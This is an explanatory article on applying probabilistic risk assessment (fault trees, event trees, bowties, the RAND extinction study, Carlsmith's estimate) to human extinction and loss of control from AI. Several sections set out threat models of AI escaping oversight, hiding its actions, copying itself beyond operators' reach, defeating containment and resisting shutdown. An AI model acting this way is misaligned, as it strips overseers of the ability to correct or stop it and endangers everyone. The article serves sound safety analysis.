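# Probabilistic risk assessment of human extinction from AI

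## What a probabilistic risk assessment is

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured estimate of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Analysts use it mainly for disasters that have happened too rarely to estimate their probability from past cases. They break the disaster down into smaller events, give each event a probability, and combine the probabilities by fixed rules. The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. Its first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report on accidents at nuclear power plants (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

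Since the 2010s, a small number of researchers have applied probabilistic risk assessment to artificial intelligence. They usually assess the risk of either extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used PRA since the 1970s, and its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) lists the steps for a power plant. Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. For each starting event, they identify the combinations of further failures, such as a pump and a valve, that would lead to core damage. Then they calculate the likelihood of each sequence and add up the likelihoods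 of those that end in the same outcome. An assessment of AI can follow the same steps, with extinction or loss of control in place of core damage.

### Three questions

The field still uses a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They define a risk analysis as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen.

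Each answer to the first question is a scenario with a probability and a consequence. Kaplan and Garrick call these three parts a triplet, (s, p, x), and define the risk as the set of all the triplets. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives the example of a fire or explosion (s), with a likelihood of 0.01% (p), that causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment (x).

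Many people define risk more simply, as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading, because the multiplication equates a rare, enormous disaster with a likely, small one. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people and the certain death of 8,000 people both come to 8,000 expected deaths, but only the first could cause human extinction.

They preferred to present risk as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and plots, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. The curve falls as the damage grows. An estimate of extinction risk is a single point at the far right of the curve, the probability that everyone dies.

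Choosing extinction as the outcome therefore nearly answers the third question, about consequences. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods…*, a review of ways to estimate existential risks, that once an analyst fixes the severity at human extinction, the probability is all that anyone needs to know. An analyst who estimates only the probability of losing control of AI must still work out the consequences, because humans might then die out or live on in worse circumstances.

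No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last entry for everything the analysts have not thought of, and giving it a probability too. According to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, analysts in modern PRAs also answer a fourth question: how confident are they in their answers to the other three?

### Combining probabilities

Most of the arithmetic rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability that a sailor drowns this year is small. The probability that a sailor drowns given a fall overboard at night is much larger. For any two events A and B,

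P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds an AI far more capable than humans this century, and a 20% chance of human extinction if someone does. The probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. Quoting the 20% without its condition would double the assessor's estimate of extinction by that route.

Two events are independent when learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. P(B given A) then equals P(B), so by the rule for AND, the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities.

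The rule for OR takes one more step. "At least one of these events happens" is the opposite of "none of them happens". Each event fails to happen with probability 1 − p, so for independent events the probability that none happens is the product of all the (1 − p) terms. Subtract that product from 1 and the result is the probability of at least one:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

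A cooling system with a main pump and a backup illustrates both rules. Suppose the main pump fails to start 1 time in 100 and the backup 1 time in 20. Engineers call the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The pumps deliver no water only if the main pump AND the backup fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

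If both pumps feed a single valve that sticks 1 time in 1,000, the water stops when both pumps fail OR the valve sticks. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − 0.0005) × (1 − 0.001), which is about 0.0015, or 1 in 667. If the plant needs this emergency water once every ten years on average, the supply will fail when needed about once in 6,700 years.

Adding 0.0005 and 0.001 gives almost the same answer, and this shortcut is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. With larger probabilities, the sum can be far too high. For two independent causes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, it is 1.3, which is more than the maximum possible probability of 1. The OR rule gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88.

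The pump calculation assumed that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that the main pump usually fails because the power has gone, and that the two pumps share some wiring, so the backup fails half the time when the main pump does. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, ten times the earlier figure, even if each pump is individually as reliable as before.

### Frequency and degree of belief

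Kaplan and Garrick gave separate names to two meanings of the word "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials. If technicians test a pump 10,000 times and count 100 failures, the frequency of failure is 1%, and other technicians can repeat the count. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, a number for how confident a person is, given the available evidence, that something is true or will happen. It applies even to events that occur only once, such as a mission to Mars, which was Kaplan's example.

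To give such numbers a fixed meaning, Kaplan and Garrick described a blindfolded person drawing from a lottery basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They defined a probability of 0.632 as the confidence that the number drawn will be 632 or lower. Someone who gives extinction a 5% probability is as confident of extinction as they would be of the person drawing one of 50 marked coupons.

Nuclear analysts often combine frequency with degree of belief. They do not know exactly how often a particular valve sticks, so they assign probabilities to a range of possible frequencies. For example, they might be 90% confident that the valve sticks no more than once in 500 tries. Kaplan called this format "probability of frequency" and thought it the most useful of all.

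Estimates of human extinction from AI are degrees of belief. The event has never happened, and nobody would survive to record it, so its frequency cannot be measured. Beard and colleagues quote Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions do not allow experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Core damage at a nuclear reactor is also rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures and use those counts to support an estimate for the whole reactor. In an AI assessment, most of the parts are themselves single events: whether anyone builds a superhuman system, whether its goals conflict with human survival, and whether governments react in time. The probabilities given to these events are degrees of belief, so the combined estimate is too, however exact the arithmetic. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls his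 own estimate subjective and "highly-unstable".

A degree of belief still has to answer to evidence. The rule for this, Bayes' theorem, follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E).

The assessor begins with a prior, the probability of a claim A before learning new evidence E, and raises it if E is more likely when A is true than when it is false. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must therefore arrive at the same figure. In practice, experts' estimates can differ widely. Beard and colleagues describe two published estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza sets off a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

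Differences between assessors' estimates are hard to resolve when there is little evidence. Kaplan illustrated this with laboratory mice. In a version with round numbers, a hundred mice receive a dose of a chemical and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness were 10%, the probability of that result would be about 3 in 100,000, so the rate is almost certainly lower. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, all hundred mice would stay healthy 99% of the time, and if it were 1 in a million, they nearly always would. The result is therefore almost no help in choosing between those two rates, and an assessor who already believed one of them will continue to believe it. Beard and colleagues regard priors as disproportionately important in the study of existential risk because evidence there is sparse.

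Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Some people disagree and conclude that nobody should state a probability without data. Kaplan and Garrick's argument is strongest for people who have to make a decision. A government that permits or forbids a technology is acting on some view of the odds, whether or not it has written that view down.

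### The attempts so far, and the reasons for them

Researchers have made four main attempts to apply these methods to catastrophe from AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016; journal version 2017) presents a fault tree without numbers. A fault tree is a diagram that works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes behind it. Carlsmith divided one route to existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) into six conditional steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10%. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) sets out the PRA for AI framework, in which assessors identify an AI system's risks, assign each a likelihood band and a severity band, and record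 the evidence and assumptions behind their choices. A June 2026 preprint estimated the chance of losing control of AI by 2070 with a bowtie, a diagram with threats and preventive barriers on the left, the unwanted event in the middle, and mitigating barriers and consequences on the right.

People make probabilistic risk assessments partly to expose assumptions. The engineer Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that a qualitative assessment typically concludes that a risk is "small", or bigger than some other risk. Such conclusions are hard to dispute usefully. Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they would communicate his best guesses better and make disagreement productive. A critic who accepts all but one of his steps can say which one is wrong and by how much. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that current assessments of AI often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Even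 a diagram without numbers helps. Barrett and Baum expected theirs to show where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for and where somebody could intervene.

Analysts also want to compare safeguards. In the invented cooling system, a backup pump with half the PFD would lower the probability of losing water from 0.0015 to 0.00125, and a valve with half the PFD would lower it to 0.001. If the two cost the same, the valve is the better purchase. This is not obvious from the PFDs alone, since the backup pump is fifty times as likely to fail as the valve. Someone with a fixed budget for making AI safer must similarly choose among research on AI goals, better ways to shut systems down, and limits on who can build them.

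Risk estimates also inform policy. Beard and colleagues argue that society has to set priorities among threats and sometimes accept more of one risk to reduce another, and that it can do neither without some quantification. Kaplan and Garrick wrote in 1981 that no risk is acceptable in isolation; people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only when they cannot get the same benefits more safely. An estimate of extinction risk is therefore one input to a choice between courses of action, alongside their costs and benefits. Governments have begun to ask AI developers to assess severe risks, though Jackson and colleagues report that governments have mostly left the method open.

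## Defining the event and listing the ways it could happen

"A 10% risk from AI" has no definite meaning until the assessor specifies the event, the date by which it would happen, and what they assume people will do to prevent it. Two assessors with identical beliefs can publish very different numbers if they specify these differently. After specifying them, an assessor can start listing the ways the event could happen.

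### The outcome

Most assessors choose extinction, existential catastrophe or loss of control as the event, but authors use these terms differently. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report on global catastrophes, use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Kasirzadeh quotes, refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". On one reading, the death of every human would not be an existential catastrophe if AI systems survived and flourished.

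Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI this century. If that happens, the assessor puts a 30% chance on everyone dying and a 40% chance on people surviving with permanently ruined prospects. Assuming neither result can happen any other way, the probability is 20% for losing control, 6% for extinction, and 14% for existential catastrophe, which includes both results. These are one person's estimates for three different events, but readers who see them reported separately might mistake them for a disagreement.

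AI could cause human extinction without anyone losing control of it. For example, a terrorist group could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. An assessment that covers only loss of control would leave this out. AI systems could also rule permanently over the surviving humans, which an assessment of extinction would not count.

### The deadline and the systems covered

Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and many others run to 2100. If the risk were a constant 0.2% a year from the start of 2027, the chance of catastrophe would be about 8% by the end of 2070 and about 14% by the end of 2100. If instead nearly all the danger comes with the first superhuman systems, and developers build those in the 2030s, the chance would be almost the same by either date. Converting an estimate from one deadline to another therefore requires an assumption about how the risk changes over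 time.

The assessor also has to say which event must happen before the deadline. If humans lost control of AI in 2069 and died out in 2090, or centuries later, that would count as "loss of control by 2070" but not as "extinction by 2070".

Some assessments cover a single AI system, while others cover all AI systems. In Wisakanto and colleagues' PRA for AI framework, assessors examine one system over a stated period, such as one or five years, and record whether the result applies to a single version or a whole product line. Small risks from individual systems can add up to a large risk for the world. If developers released 200 systems, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 18%.

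### The baseline

Analysts in many industries distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. The distinction is fairly clear for a power plant, because an engineer can take the backup pump out of the diagram and recalculate, but it is much harder to take the safeguards out of an assessment of AI.

One reason is that developers build many of the safeguards into the product. The training that stops a chatbot from giving harmful advice is closely tied to the training that makes it follow instructions, and a system with neither would be a different system with different risks. Another is that some dangerous abilities only make sense in relation to a safeguard. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), before AI could cause humanity to lose control, it would need to get much better at planning far ahead on its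 own, concealing what it does, escaping human oversight, reaching systems in the physical world and preventing people from switching it off. How good a system must be at evading oversight depends on how good the oversight is, and if there is none, the system doesn't need that skill.

People also react to danger. According to *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would happen only if the human ability to learn about the threat and respond to it were insufficient. A "no mitigation" baseline therefore describes a world in which governments, companies and ordinary people watch a disaster develop and do nothing. There is no evidence about such a world because it has never existed. How strongly people react also depends on how much warning they get, including from published risk estimates.

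An unstated baseline can lead to double counting. An expert might give a 10% probability of catastrophe while assuming ordinary human oversight. If an analyst treats this as the risk without oversight and multiplies it by a 20% chance that oversight fails, the resulting 2% counts the benefit of oversight twice. Analysts can make this mistake less likely by describing the baseline concretely, for example that developers keep their current safeguards and governments pass no new laws, and by estimating the risk under each alternative policy separately.

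### Searching for pathways

With the event settled, the assessor needs a list of ways it could happen. It is tempting to write down the dangers that people already talk about. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted a more systematic search, so their framework sends assessors through four categories of what they call system aspects:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as reasoning and planning.
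- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about, such as cybersecurity, biology or human psychology.
- **Affordances** are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- **Impact domains** are where harm would fall: on individuals, society or the biosphere.

Each category divides into narrower groups, then single aspects, then particular hazards. Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider both harm from competence, such as a system that plans its way around its safety rules, and harm from incompetence, such as a system that mismanages a nuclear plant because it misunderstands cause and effect. In more thorough versions, they also consider combinations of aspects. For example, an AI with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge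 of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network could plan attacks that would be impossible if it lacked any one of these.

Assessors then trace pathways forward and backward. Working forward, they might start with advanced reasoning and follow it to the discovery of a security flaw, the disruption of critical infrastructure and harm to society. Working backward, they might start with the mass manipulation of a population, which requires an advanced model of human psychology, and conclude that the system would need sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behavior. Forward tracing can reveal outcomes that assessors had not considered. Backward tracing checks whether the forward search missed a route to an important outcome, and it suits an assessment of extinction because the endpoint is already fixed.

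Assessors give each scenario a severity level from 1 to 6, defined in terms of deaths, money, jobs, the environment and social order. A scenario can therefore reach the top level through the collapse of civilization even if the death toll is uncertain.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Example given in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
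| 3. Severe | 700 | The September 11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The scale has nine likelihood levels, from 0 to 8. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, level 7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each level below that is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, such as building a perpetual motion machine. The published table has no level for probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. To choose a level, assessors estimate the conditional probability of each step in the pathway and combine them.

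A second table assigns a risk level from 0 to 9 to each pair of severity and likelihood levels. The summary shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that many minor scenarios cannot dilute a serious one. If a team still disagrees after discussion, it keeps the highest estimate.

These bands are too coarse at the top for a study of extinction, although wide bands let assessors avoid claiming precision they do not have. They have no separate level for extinction, so a disaster that kills 500 million people ranks the same as one that kills eight billion. Any globally catastrophic scenario with a probability of 1% or more gets the maximum risk level of 9, so Carlsmith's 5% would score the same as an estimate of 90%. The framework is better suited to comparing AI systems and finding their most dangerous features than to estimating the probability of extinction.

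Its record of assumptions would be useful in any assessment. Assessors record the time frame, the version of the AI system they examined, how much access they had to it, and which guardrails they assumed. For each scenario, they also record the steps, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how much the estimate would change if a critical assumption were different.

### Physical routes to extinction

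In its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American research organization RAND started from extinction and asked how AI could cause it. As Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, without assessing whether it would try.

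The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team found extinction by pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely,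 but did not rule it out.

The third route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave none. The RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

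The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died. They considered extinction implausible unless someone or something deliberately pursued it, and very hard to achieve even then. They also noted that the routes could be combined. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers.

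The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organization, objected to the study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), pointing out that a future AI need not be limited to three technologies that people already worry about. This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion from the study, because finding three scenarios unconvincing does not establish RAND's hypothesis, which a single convincing one would refute.

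The Observatory's main argument is that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly one in every 8,000. That figure leaves out those killed in the fighting before the bombing, and a single case proves little about AI. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

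The argument matters because RAND assumes, in setting its requirements, that humans can still resist. An AI that secretly manufactures greenhouse gases has to hide them from people who would otherwise stop it, but an AI that has already taken control doesn't, and it might not need extinction as an objective either. In Bostrom's thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh retells, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use the atoms in their bodies. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that exterminating a resisting humanity would be difficult, but much weaker evidence about extinction after humans have lost control.

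### Gradual collapse

RAND's scenarios and the Observatory's both involve an AI that overpowers humanity. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of catastrophe decisive and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which AI causes many smaller harms that gradually weaken society. Disinformation might erode trust in elections and the press, automated cyberattacks might damage banks and power grids, and surveillance might undermine confidence in governments. Each problem makes the others harder to fix. A crisis that society would once have survived could then set off a chain of failures from which it never recovers.

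A risk assessment can easily miss such a pathway, because it has no single starting event and most of its steps look minor. An assessor who rates each harm separately might put all of them at severity level 3 and miss that together they belong at level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues include accumulation among the mechanisms that assessors can consider, but only in the optional, deeper versions of their procedure. Some definitions exclude the pathway. For example, Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

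Kasirzadeh argues that gradual collapse is possible and deserves attention, but does not estimate its probability or how much damage society could absorb before collapsing. The importance of gradual collapse also depends on which outcome is being assessed. A permanent collapse of civilization would be an existential catastrophe, but if Vermeer is right that a few thousand survivors could revive the species, it would usually not lead to extinction.

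### What the list leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with incomplete lists by adding a final entry for everything the analysts had not thought of. An experiment suggests that people give this entry far too little weight. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when causes are missing from a diagram of things that can go wrong.

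*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which three groups of college students saw fault trees of reasons why a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Each of the other two groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading.

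Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. Students who saw a tree without those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", six times as much. They put only about twice as much there, and attributed most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did little better than the students.

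Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested three explanations for the effect: unlisted causes do not come to mind, people are unsure which causes belong under which heading, and people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Any of these could affect an assessment of AI. The problem may well be worse there, because assessors have no past AI catastrophe to recall, whereas every mechanic has seen a faulty ignition.

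Omitting pathways lowers an estimate, because the probability that at least one pathway leads to catastrophe can only stay the same or rise as the list grows. If three independent pathways have probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the chance that at least one occurs is 8.7%. Adding a fourth independent pathway with a probability of 5% would raise it to 13.3%. This is why people often describe an estimate based on known scenarios as a lower bound.

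The assessor's total of 8.7% is a lower bound only if the probabilities on the list are not too high. If the three listed pathways really had probabilities of 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and all unlisted pathways together had a probability of 2%, the true total would be 6.3%. The assessor's total would then be too high despite leaving out the unlisted pathways.

Several things can inflate the total probability. Slovic and colleagues found that people generally overestimate rare causes of death, especially dramatic ones such as tornadoes, and they warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch of a fault tree was more important when it was presented as two. An assessor who lists "AI seizes power through cyberattacks" and "AI seizes power through infrastructure" as separate pathways may also count some futures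 twice. The PRA for AI framework's rule of keeping the highest estimate when a team disagrees raises the total too.

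## Drawing fault trees, event trees and bowtie diagrams

Analysts turn a list of pathways into a diagram to show how the events in those pathways combine. They can work backward from the disaster with a fault tree, work forward from an early failure with an event tree, or join the two in a bowtie.

### Fault trees

To draw a fault tree, the analyst writes the top event at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst writes these causes on the next line down and connects them to the top event with a gate. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The analyst then repeats this for each new event, stopping at events simple enough to estimate, such as a pump failing to start.

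Barrett and Baum call their fault tree ASI-PATH, for Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers one path to ASI, in which people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and each version builds a better one in a "takeoff" that ends in ASI. The top event is a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, that the ASI causes after gaining enough power to dominate the world.

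Six conditions feed into the top event through AND gates. Three of them give the superintelligence its power:

- A takeoff that ends in superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the takeoff or keeps the resulting AI from gaining power over humanity.

The other three lead it to use that power catastrophically:

- People fail to make its goals safe.
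- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum break down three of these conditions further: a seed AI is built, containment fails, and the AI's goals are not made safe. A seed AI could have a new design, of which the model includes several kinds, or be a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. These are alternatives, so they meet at OR gates. Brain emulation has an AND gate below it because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the simulation.

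Analysts use a finished fault tree to find its minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of events that together cause the top event, but would not cause it if any one of them were removed. The cooling system with two pumps and a shared valve has two minimal cut sets. One is the failure of both pumps, and the other is the valve sticking. The second contains only one event, which means that nothing backs up the valve.

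ASI-PATH has seven minimal ways to create a seed AI, counting the "other" branches. If the remaining five conditions stay as single events, the tree has seven minimal cut sets, all of which include those five conditions. The cut set for brain emulation contains eight events, and the other six contain six each. Preventing brain emulation would therefore remove only one cut set, while reliable containment would remove all seven.

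A catastrophe that requires at least six conditions could still be likely, since some of them could be close to certain. For example, Barrett and Baum cite Bostrom's view that nobody could deter a superintelligence with that much power. If each condition had a 90% probability given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 53%.

The choice of gate can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself, openness to correction during the takeoff, and any other measure. They do not know whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing. The probability that safety fails is 0.8% if one working measure is enough, since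 all four would have to fail, and 76% if all four are necessary. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate a probability. At 50% each, the combined probability of failure is 38%, which is far from the result of either version.

One gate in the model is also unclear. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they describe an AI that takes off *and* is then not contained. The AND reading makes more sense, since a contained superintelligence has not gained power over anyone. With failure probabilities of 50% and 40%, an AND gate gives 20% and an OR gate gives 70%.

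ASI-PATH includes five interventions, with arrows to the events they could influence. Review boards could block risky seed AI projects or require containment. Funding for safety research could help people make an AI's goals safe. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, could help people keep up with a slow takeoff. Confinement, such as keeping the AI disconnected from the outside world, could prevent an escape, as could enforcement by other AIs. Most arrows point to the lowest events in the tree, because an intervention may work well on one branch and badly on another. A review board might easily find a large project to build a brain-like AI, but have little influence over an AI that emerges from the internet.

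Barrett and Baum left out the numbers because many of the probabilities are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. They thought the task was possible and named it as an important next step.

### Event trees

An event tree begins after something has gone wrong. The analyst writes the starting event on the left, then lists the remaining safeguards in the order they would act. At each safeguard the line splits into branches for success and failure, and each branch gets a conditional probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

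Suppose an AI agent has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, and its operators cannot stop the copies. In this invented example, there is an 80% chance that someone finds the copies quickly. If so, companies and governments try to shut them all down, with a 60% chance of success. If any copies survive, the last safeguard is to keep them away from laboratories, power grids and other systems they could use to cause a catastrophe. This has a 70% chance of working if people know about the copies and a 40% chance if they don't.

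| Copies found? | All shut down? | Kept from critical systems? | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Control regained | 48% |
| Yes | No | Yes | Copies survive, no catastrophe | 22.4% |
| Yes | No | No | Catastrophe | 9.6% |
| No | Not attempted | Yes | Copies survive, no catastrophe | 8% |
| No | Not attempted | No | Catastrophe | 12% |

The probabilities of the two catastrophic paths add up to 21.6%. More than half of that comes from the cases in which nobody finds the copies, although these are only a fifth of all cases. Raising the chance of finding them from 80% to 90% would lower the total to 16.8%.

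All these figures apply only if the agent has already escaped. If a fault tree gave a 5% probability of escape, the probability of catastrophe by this route would be 5% of 21.6%, or about 1.1%.

The branches of an event tree can represent things other than safeguards, such as dates. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) includes a tree with a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100, showing when a conceptual breakthrough might lead to superintelligence.

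### Bowties

A fault tree turned on its side, with an event tree attached to its top event, looks like a bow tie. The method originated at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in the 1970s. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* credits David Gill of ICI with developing it, probably from an earlier chart called a cause-consequence diagram. Few companies used it for major hazards before the Piper Alpha oil platform was destroyed in the North Sea in 1988. The official inquiry criticized the oil industry's understanding of its risks, and Shell responded by developing the method further and building it into its safety management.

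The usual guide is now *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and the Energy Institute, a British professional institute for the energy industry. The table below lists the elements of a bowtie, with a gasoline tank and the escaped AI agent as examples.

| Element | Meaning | Gasoline tank | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An activity or thing that could cause harm | Storing gasoline in a large tank | Running an agent that can edit its developer's code |
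| Threat | A cause that leads to the top event unless a barrier stops it | Pumping more fuel into the tank than it can hold | The agent tries to copy itself to outside computers |
| Preventive barrier | A safeguard that stops the threat | A sensor that shuts the inlet valve | A system that detects and blocks the transfer |
| Top event | The moment when control is lost | The tank overflows | Copies run where the operators cannot stop them |
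| Mitigating barrier | A safeguard that limits the harm afterward | A wall around the tank | Hosting companies find and shut down the copies |
| Consequence | The harm that can follow | Deaths in a vapor explosion | Extinction through engineered pathogens |
| Degradation factor | Something that weakens a barrier | Nobody tests the sensor | Staff exempt the agent's traffic from checks |

Degradation factors often explain why a barrier fails. When a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, its overfill switch failed because staff had not restored it correctly after maintenance a few months earlier. Burning gasoline then melted the sealant in the surrounding walls, and fuel escaped through them. A bowtie can also show degradation controls, such as regular tests of the switch, which keep a barrier working.

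Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, recommend drawing the diagram in a workshop, starting with the hazard and the top event. The team adds the consequences next, because knowing how bad the event could be helps to define the threats. It then adds the threats, the barriers on both sides, and finally the degradation factors.

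A bowtie diagram doesn't show the logic gates in the underlying trees. Several threats leading to one top event form an OR gate. A threat and the failure of its barrier form an AND gate, since both must occur for that threat to cause the top event. The diagram also omits the branches on which a safeguard succeeds, which makes it easier to read. CCPS and the Energy Institute treat it as a qualitative tool. To calculate a probability, an analyst has to restore the gates and the missing branches.

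### What counts as a barrier

Under industry guidance, a barrier must pass three tests. It must be effective, meaning it can stop the threat completely or, on the right-hand side of the diagram, greatly reduce the harm. It must be independent of the threat and of the other barriers on the same line. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check whether it works. Unless a barrier works just by being there, as a crash barrier does, it also needs a way to detect the problem, decide what to do and act in time.

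The tests usually leave at most about five preventive barriers for each threat. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper on the guide, shows a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed preventive barriers and 32 mitigating ones. It warns that such diagrams can convince managers that an accident is impossible. Many of the boxes in bad bowties are things like staff training, which helps a barrier work but cannot stop an accident by itself.

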